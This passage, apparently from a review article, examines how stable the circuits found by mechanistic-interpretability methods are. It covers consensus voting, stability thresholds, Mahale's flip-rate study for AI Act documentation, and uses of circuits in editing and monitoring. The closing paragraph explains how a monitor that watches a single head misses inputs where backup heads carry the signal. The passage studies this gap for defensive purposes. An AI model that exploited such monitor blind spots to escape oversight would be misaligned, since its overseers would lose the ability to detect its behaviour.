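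The gains look larger in ResNet-101, an image classifier in which the components are channels. Certified circuits for 100 object classes reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the channels, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels. But the full model scored only 78%. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full model scored 7% and the certified circuits scored 94%. Each circuit was tested only on images of the class it was built for, so a circuit that always answered with that class would score 100%. Circuits that are right so much more often than the model do not reproduce its behaviour. In a vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to GPT-2's, the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two points.

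In ResNet-101, keeping every channel that won more than 50% of the same 1,000 votes improved on a single run, and raising the threshold to 95% improved the result further. Storing each image's scores and averaging them over different subsets keeps the total time for 1,000 runs to 2.4 times that of one run. The same method should work for EAP-IG, which averages scores over prompts, but not for ACDC, whose later tests depend on which edges it has already removed.

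### Consensus over pruning thresholds

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and varies the pruning thresholds. The method builds one attribution graph and prunes it with several pairs of thresholds, each with one for features and one for edges. Each threshold sets how much of the total influence the retained features or edges must account for. The consensus circuit contains the edges that survive pruning under every pair.

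Taking the consensus across settings that differ only in strictness produces nothing new, because the strictest circuit lies inside all the others and so is the consensus. For example, cutting one ranking at 50, 100 and 200 edges gives a consensus of the top 50 edges. This happened with Parekh's three nested settings on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

Parekh's solution is to loosen one threshold while tightening the other. The pair (0.6, 0.99) keeps few features but many of the edges between them, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps more features and fewer edges. With nine pairs, the pruned graphs had a mean J of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. The consensus matched one of the nine graphs on 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

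Crossing the thresholds may achieve less than these counts suggest. If the two thresholds worked independently, a single pruning with the strictest feature threshold and the strictest edge threshold would return the same circuit as the consensus. The influence retained in Gemma is consistent with this, at 0.808 for the nine crossed settings and 0.817 for the strictest nested one.

The consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs, yet reportedly retain 81% of the influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. A later summary of *CIRCUS* reports circuits 28 times smaller that retain 86%, and adds 50 reasoning tasks. The influence figures are hard to interpret. In one analysis of 20 prompts, the consensus edges retain 78% of the influence, and the edges that appear in at least half of the graphs but not all carry 45%. The two groups have no edges in common, yet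 their percentages add up to 123%, so they cannot be shares of the same total.

Activation patching gives clearer evidence that the consensus matters. Parekh copied the activity of the consensus features from a prompt with a different answer into the original prompt, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The shift averaged 19.4 for the consensus features, 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for all the features in the union, so the consensus produced 57% of the union's shift. The best single setting for each prompt still did better than the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts, but that setting can be chosen only after seeing the results.

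Parekh claims no bound on false selections because the settings are a fixed list, not random samples. An edge's frequency depends on that list, and adding several strict settings would lower the frequency of most edges. Every graph also comes from the same prompt, so the frequencies give no information about other wordings.

### Real parts that split the vote

A vote can eliminate components that the model needs. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, simulated data in which ten features were noisy copies of one important hidden variable. Because the lasso usually keeps only one of several such copies, each copy's selection frequency tends towards 10%. Stability selection therefore ranked the copies below many weaker features, although any one copy would have been the best choice for prediction. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted worse than the lasso alone.

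Interchangeable edges lower each other's frequency in the same way. In the invented case where each run draws 30 edges from a pool of 45, every edge has a frequency of 67%, so a threshold of 90% gives an empty core even if every circuit works. A core can also be too incomplete to work alone. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all word-frequency bands reached only 12% accuracy on the copying task.

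To address this, Faletto and Bien count how often a run selects at least one member of a group. This works when the analyst knows the groups in advance. For circuits, the analyst would first have to test which edges can replace one another.

Filtering can also make a circuit less like the model. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap samples. In GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges changed sign between samples on the indirect-object task, helping the right answer in some and hurting it in others. The team removed edges whose scores were not consistently positive or consistently negative, and tested the resulting circuits on six model-task combinations.

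Two measures, each calculated over a range of circuit sizes, gave different results for the filter. The first increases with circuit performance, even beyond that of the full model, and the filter improved it in all six cases on the validation data. The second tracks any departure from the full model's performance, and the filter increased that departure in four cases. In GPT-2 small it more than doubled, from 0.041 to 0.097, and in Qwen-2.5 on the same task it rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

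The filter is also more lenient than it looks. The spread of an edge's score across bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error of its average, but the filter divides that spread by √10 before building a 95% interval. An edge therefore passes if its average is only 0.62 standard errors beyond the cutoff, instead of the 1.96 that a correct 95% interval would require.

### Edges that recur in every task

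A core can also contain many generic edges. Of the four most frequent edges in Méloux and colleagues' later-year circuits, three start at MLP blocks, and the fourth connects head 9.9, the name-copying head, to the output.

Selection frequencies on unrelated tasks would expose edges that appear regardless of the task. Suppose one edge appears in 95% of the later-year runs and 90% of the runs for other tasks, while another appears in 80% of the later-year runs and 5% of the others. A 90% threshold on the later-year runs keeps the first edge and drops the second, although the second is much more informative about how the model handles years. Reporting both frequencies lets readers see which edges are specific to the task.

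### Testing a core on fresh inputs

A core always looks stable in the runs that produced it, because the analyst chose edges that recurred in those runs. Repeating the vote on the same data is not an independent test. When Anani and colleagues ran their procedure on ImageNet photographs with 40 random seeds, the certified circuits had a mean J of 0.973. Since the photographs were the same each time, this shows that 1,000 votes are enough to give consistent results across seeds. When they rediscovered circuits on other collections of images, certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones. That is a better test, but it covers only image models.

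A core may be no more stable than an ordinary circuit when both are recomputed on fresh prompts. Suppose every edge's score has the same standard error, σ. An edge then appears in more than 90% of resampled circuits when its measured score is at least 1.28σ above the cutoff. The core is therefore a top-$k$ list with a higher cutoff, and noise in a fresh set of prompts will move edges across that cutoff too. In the earlier example with σ = 0.01 and 20 edges for every 0.01 of score, two 200-edge circuits had a J of 0.89. Their 90% cores would have about 174 edges each and share about 163, for a J of 0.88.

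Voting helps when some edges are noisier than others, because it removes edges with high but erratic scores. It also helps when few edges have scores near the new cutoff. To check whether voting helped, an analyst can build one core from each half of the prompts and see whether the two cores overlap more than two ordinary top-$k$ lists of the same size do. An analyst can also reduce the noise in the scores. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a scoring method called CEAP gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG across four subsets of the data, with comparable faithfulness.

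For claims about equivalent inputs, each discovery run should use a single template. If runs mix templates, an edge that matters for only one template can appear in every run's circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* recommends discovering a circuit separately for each template because different templates activate distinct circuits. A core taken across templates would keep only what those circuits share.

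Some wordings should be held out to test the core. An edge that the method selects for 80% of wordings has a 33% chance of appearing in all of the first five circuits, so even a core of edges shared by all five contains some that will be missing from later circuits. If a core of 100 edges comes from five wordings, and circuits found on five new wordings contain 85 of those edges on average, its estimated stability is 85%, even if all 100 edges appeared in every original circuit.

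## How much instability undermines a mechanistic claim?

Whether a 60% overlap between circuits is a problem depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that head 9.9 copies the name to the output, that head needs to keep appearing across runs, but the rest of the circuit can change. If the claim is that 200 particular edges are the mechanism, 80 mismatched edges are a serious problem. Each published stability threshold applies one number to the whole set, regardless of the claim.

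### Where the thresholds come from

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a threshold of mean J above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, but give no derivation for it. They report bootstrap results for eight combinations of task and model, and only GPT-2 small's single-edge agreement circuit passes. The next highest mean J is 0.69.

Large circuits reach a high J more easily because they overlap more by chance. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software library for finding and using circuits, reports a mean J of 0.80 to 0.92 for six models on two tasks. Those circuits keep about 70% of all heads and MLP blocks, and random circuits of that size would have a J of about 0.54. Correcting for chance reduces a J of 0.80 to 0.63 for these circuits, but raises it to 0.89 for 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small because the corrected measure uses a different scale. Each mean also covers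 only three samples of prompts.

The 0.5 threshold for the Kuncheva index comes from an exploratory experiment on whether to combine the rankings from several runs. In each of two versions of that experiment, the index pointed to the better option on eight of ten data sets. Coin flips would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, and Kuncheva seems to have chosen the cutoff using the same results. Later users left out this context. For example, *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (Colombelli, Kowalski and Recamonde-Mendoza, 2021) credits Kuncheva with proposing that values above 0.5 mean high stability.

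Nogueira and colleagues grade Φ as poor below 0.40, intermediate to good from 0.40 to 0.75, and excellent above that. They borrowed the scale from Fleiss' kappa, which is mathematically equal to Φ. But a scale for agreement between doctors doesn't establish how much agreement is needed to support a claim about a network.

For two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, the thresholds translate into these overlaps.

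| Threshold | Edges the circuits must share |
|---|---|
| Φ of 0.40 | 81 |
| Kuncheva index of 0.5 | 101 |
| Φ of 0.75 | 151 |
| J of 0.8 | 178 |

Two circuits that share 140 edges would count as highly stable, intermediate to good, or unstable, depending on the threshold. None of the thresholds corresponds to a conclusion that holds at 151 shared edges but fails at 140.

Nogueira and colleagues' test of whether the true stability exceeds a chosen value $\Phi_0$ is more useful. It computes

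$$V=\frac{\hat\Phi-\Phi_0}{\sqrt v}$$

and requires V to be at least 1.645 for significance at the 5% level. An estimate of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04 gives V = 1.25 against a $\Phi_0$ of 0.75, so it doesn't establish "excellent" stability even on the borrowed scale. The test accounts for sampling error, but the analyst still has to derive $\Phi_0$ from the claim.

### Whether a head takes part

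A claim about one head depends on how often that head is selected. Suppose each of 100 runs returns ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, with two the same every time and the other eight drawn at random from the rest. Φ is only 0.19, but the two constant heads are selected in every run, which is about the strongest support selection frequencies can give to the claim that they take part.

Conversely, a circuit can have a high Φ even though some of its heads are unstable. If nine heads appear in every run and two others alternate in the tenth place, Φ is about 0.95, but each of the alternating heads appears in only half of the runs. The high score would not support an explanation built on one of those two heads.

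Fewer runs give a less precise estimate of how often a head appears in the circuit. If a head appears in 97 of 100 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is roughly 92% to 99%. If a head appears under all five wordings tested, its true frequency could plausibly be as low as 55%, because a head with that frequency would appear under all five about 5% of the time.

How often a head appears in discovered circuits depends on the method as well as the model. In *CircuitKIT*'s comparison on indirect object identification, three variants of edge attribution patching placed nine or ten of the 15 known heads near the top of their rankings. CD-T, which needs no corrupted prompts, placed none of them in its top 15 components, 12 of which were MLP blocks. A low frequency is even weaker evidence than a high one, because a method may leave out a head when another head can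 do the same job. To claim that a head plays no part, a researcher has to intervene directly on it and on its possible substitutes.

### Whether a circuit suffices

"These components suffice" is a claim about performance, so it requires faithfulness on inputs that the researcher did not use for discovery. Other runs may find different circuits that also suffice. The two GPT-2 circuits that Chen, Jin and colleagues constructed have a J of 0.04, but both pick the right name every time.

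The average over new inputs can hide failures. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.955 on 18 wordings and 0.40 on two others, its mean is 0.90. Supporting a claim about the task in general would require reporting the result for each wording, or at least for the worst one.

A circuit could recur in every run and still fail to explain the behaviour. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 17 of 59 circuits found with ordinary edge attribution patching had a faithfulness below 0.3 on new prompts of the same kind used to find them, and four of those scored zero or less.

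The claim also has to be stated with the test used. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define a test, including what replaces the excluded signals and whether the replacement covers every token. In Gemma-2-2B, *CircuitKIT*'s indirect-object circuit scored 1.00 when the excluded edges carried values from a corrupted prompt, but 0.24 when zeros replaced the excluded components.

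A circuit can also be sufficient for a task without being specific to it. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models represent gender, found that a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun task than the circuit identified for that task.

### Calling it *the* circuit

Claiming to have found "the" circuit, rather than "a" circuit, adds two requirements. Runs must return nearly the same set of edges, and no different set may be equally faithful. Suppose two runs share 196 of 200 edges, which passes every threshold in the table. If a researcher can replace 50 of those edges with others without losing faithfulness, the circuit is stable but is only one of several.

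Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete, meaning it leaves out nothing the model uses, to be relatively unique. Completeness is hard to check because Wang and colleagues' definition requires comparing the circuit with the full model after removing the same components from both, for every possible subset of the circuit. Their circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million subsets. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls the exact test computationally intractable.

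Another test, which takes less compute, replaces parts of the circuit. In *Circuit Condensation*, swapping a circuit's heads for others from the same layers lowered median accuracy by 0.62 and left 30 of 32 circuits at chance. This shows that not just any heads from those layers would work, though a carefully chosen set still might. The models had also undergone extra training to concentrate the behaviour in few edges, which may have removed alternatives that an ordinary model would have.

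The CD-T result falls short of a counterexample because the methods disagreed about which components matter most but did not find two separate circuits. CD-T's circuit was faithful and had none of the known heads in its top 15, but the circuits in that comparison each kept about 109 of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks. Any two sets of that size share at least 62 components.

### Comparing two tasks

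To claim that the circuits for tasks A and B differ, a researcher has to show that runs on different tasks agree less than runs on the same task. The quantity of interest is

$$S=\bar J_{\text{within}}-\bar J_{\text{between}}.$$

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses a difference of this form to test whether a vision transformer's circuits are more similar for related classes of images than for unrelated ones. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) searched repeatedly for where models hold hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The searches agreed more within a domain than between domains.

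If J is 0.40 within each task and 0.15 between tasks, S is 0.25 and the two tasks' circuits differ, even though J within each task is well below 0.8. If J is 0.90 both within and between tasks, the circuits are very stable, but there is no evidence that they differ.

An analyst can test S by recalculating it after shuffling the task labels of whole runs, but the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With three runs per task, the six runs can be divided into two equal groups in only ten ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. With five runs per task, there are 126 ways, and the minimum p-value is 0.008.

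A positive S shows only that the method selects different components. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiment, S was about 0.02 in Pythia-1.4B and statistically reliable, yet circuits transferred between word frequencies with little loss. A researcher also needs a transfer test to conclude that the computations differ.

### Placing a behaviour in the network

A claim that summarises a circuit, such as "the behaviour sits in late layers", can remain true even if most of the circuit's edges change. For example, two 200-edge circuits that share 30 edges have a Jaccard similarity (J) of only 0.08. But if 180 edges in each circuit end in the last four of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, both circuits support this claim.

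However, the summary needs its own random baseline. Later units have more possible inputs, so 57% of GPT-2 small's edges end in the last four layers and only 9% in the first four. The 90% in this example is well above that baseline. If two circuits had 114 late edges each, most of the edges in both would also be late, but the same would be true of a typical random selection.

### Mahale's test of a derived statement

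Mahale's August 2026 study directly measured how often such a summary changes. It starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation of the system's general logic. A circuit is useful evidence for that documentation only if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would file a compatible statement.

Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, combining seven discovery objectives, seven ways of replacing excluded signals, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four measures of circuit quality, three size thresholds, two prompt wordings and five random samples of prompts. Each option came from published work, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. Two of the replacement methods do not use the corrupted prompt, so there were 18,480 distinct combinations. Every run with one discovery objective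 crashed, leaving 15,840.

More than half of the 15,840 combinations, 8,279, returned no circuit. Settings that scored a circuit by the damage from removing it nearly always returned one, but settings that scored it by how well it worked alone returned none 78% of the time. As a result, one of the four quality measures accounts for 52% of the 7,561 remaining combinations.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement that gave its dominant layers (early, middle or late) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is how often two combinations drawn at random lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, it equals

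$$F=1-\sum_c\frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}.$$ The flip rate was 73%, alongside the mean J of 0.14. The most common statement, with 41%, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next, with 28%, placed it in late layers.

Circuit size explains much of this variation. Of the circuits classed as sparse, 74% were late, while 84% of the distributed ones were early. Both results could come from the same ranking of edges. If the few strongest edges lie in late layers and the many weaker ones in earlier layers, a strict cutoff would yield a sparse, late circuit and a loose cutoff would yield a distributed, early one.

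Removing size from the statement lowered the flip rate to 57%. Also comparing only circuits of equal size lowered it to 27%, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. Random circuits had a flip rate of 38% under the same restrictions, so the discovered circuits carry some information about location.

The 27% is an average, and the rate varies widely with circuit size. Mahale's breakdown by size, which keeps the size class in the statement, gives almost the same average. There, circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges always yield a single statement, and pairs of these large circuits make up 40% of all equal-size pairs. Among equal-size circuits with at most 2,000 edges, statements differ in about 45% of pairs. The agreement among large circuits is weak evidence of stability, because random circuits of more than a thousand edges also always yield a single statement.

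### Did the inputs matter?

Mahale also measured how far the flip rate fell when all analysts used the same option for one setting. Standardising the quality measure lowered it from 73% to 59%. Standardising the prompt wording lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, and standardising the sample of prompts lowered it by 0.1. Most of the disagreement between analysts therefore came from their methods.

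Rewording can often change a statement even when standardising the wording doesn't lower the flip rate, because standardising a setting helps only when its options favour different statements overall. Suppose half of the combinations of the other settings yield "early" and half yield "late" under each wording, but rewording reverses every individual result. The flip rate would be 50% whether or not everyone used the same wording. Measuring the effect of wording requires comparing pairs of runs that differ only in wording.

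To test whether the circuits did the same job despite their different edges, Mahale compared their right and wrong answers prompt by prompt. The circuits agreed 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

That conclusion goes further than the data support. The least accurate size group averaged 51%, close to guessing between two names, so its results can't show whether working circuits are interchangeable. The most accurate group averaged 95%. Two circuits with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 90% of prompts but have a kappa of zero. The low kappa in this group means that the circuits' rare errors fall on different prompts. Mahale also doesn't state whether both circuits were compared on the same prompts. If the comparison matched answers across different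 random samples, kappa would automatically be near zero.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication in Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### A criterion for filing

Mahale proposes that a provider may file a statement only if enough of the defensible settings lead to it. If $\pi^*$ is the share of settings that yield the most common statement, the criterion for a tolerance α is

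$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha.$$

A tolerance of 0.20 requires 80% agreement. Measured agreement was 41%, and it reached only 73% in the simplest version, which had two possible statements. The provider must list the settings with a citation for each option, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report how many settings returned nothing.

This comes closer to testing a claim than a threshold on J does, because it checks the statement that someone will rely on. It also doesn't require a regulator to decide which discovery method is right. But the tolerance is a judgement about how much disagreement is acceptable. With two possible statements, 80% agreement means that two analysts disagree 32% of the time. That would pass the filing criterion at that tolerance but fail Mahale's own 20% limit on flips.

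The result also depends on which settings count. If the 8,279 empty circuits were counted as supporting no statement, the leading share would fall from 41% to 20%. A provider could instead raise the share by listing only settings that produce very large circuits, which all yielded the same statement. Requiring citations makes this harder but does not prevent it, and the statement could be false even if every listed setting yields it.

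### When preserved function is enough

One could argue from Bayat Makou and colleagues' results that if different circuits perform the same task, it should not matter which one a method returns. This argument is strong when someone only needs a circuit that performs the task, but weak when they need to know which components are involved. Even identical outputs do not establish that the algorithm is the same. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* treats matching outputs as necessary for matching the model's algorithm, which leaves open whether they are sufficient.

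For auditing, the reply holds if the audited statement is about behaviour, such as "this circuit reproduces the model's refusals on these requests", because another auditor can confirm it with a different circuit. It fails if the statement names heads or layers, because the second auditor may file an incompatible report. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines, including a check that a method's results get worse on null baselines. Such a check would catch a method that finds convincing circuits even in null baselines, but it would not catch two valid circuits that lead to different reports.

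Even a claim about behaviour has to specify how the circuit's function was measured. *CircuitKIT* includes a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When activations outside the circuit were set to their values on harmless requests, the circuit recovered 85% of the refusal effect, and paraphrasing didn't change its score. When they were set to zero instead, the model favoured complying. An auditor who saw only the first result would overestimate what the circuit can do alone.

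An edit's success depends on how the model behaves afterwards, so an unstable circuit can still be a useful guide for editing. Agreement about location also doesn't ensure a good edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), three ways of locating factual recall agreed closely in both models tested, but the scores tracked the best layers to edit much more closely in one model (correlation 0.98) than in the other (0.33). *Where Identity Lives* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing scores need not predict which layer gives the most successful edit.

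However, preserved function is not a reliable guide to editing a model. *CircuitKIT* used each of ten methods to select 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's heads and MLP blocks for removal. Methods with more faithful circuits tended to leave the model less accurate at answering yes-or-no questions (a rank correlation of −0.78), although this test covered only one model and one task. In a separate fine-tuning test, updating the weights that a method ranked highest was no better than updating the same number of randomly selected weights, with a mean accuracy difference of −0.001 over 16 combinations of method and model.

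Interchangeable circuits are a problem when the goal is to remove a capability, because if either of two routes can produce an answer, deleting one leaves the capability in place. Das and Roy therefore follow their main edit with further training to suppress alternative routes. In Qwen3-8B, changing 1% of the parameters lowered accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions from 62% to 41% while keeping 96% of general performance. Strong enough retraining could still partly restore the knowledge, so evaluating this kind of edit requires testing whether the knowledge can be recovered, as well as testing the circuit.

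Monitoring depends even more on particular parts of the model. If a monitor raises an alarm when one head carries a certain signal, but the model uses a different head on 30% of the relevant inputs, the monitor misses those inputs even though the model's behaviour is the same. Backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the usual ones, make this a realistic concern, although Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits rather than monitors. An unstable discovery method is harmless here only if the head still carries the signal on inputs where the method fails to select it. An engineer can check this by recording the head's activity on labelled examples in many wordings and counting the misses.
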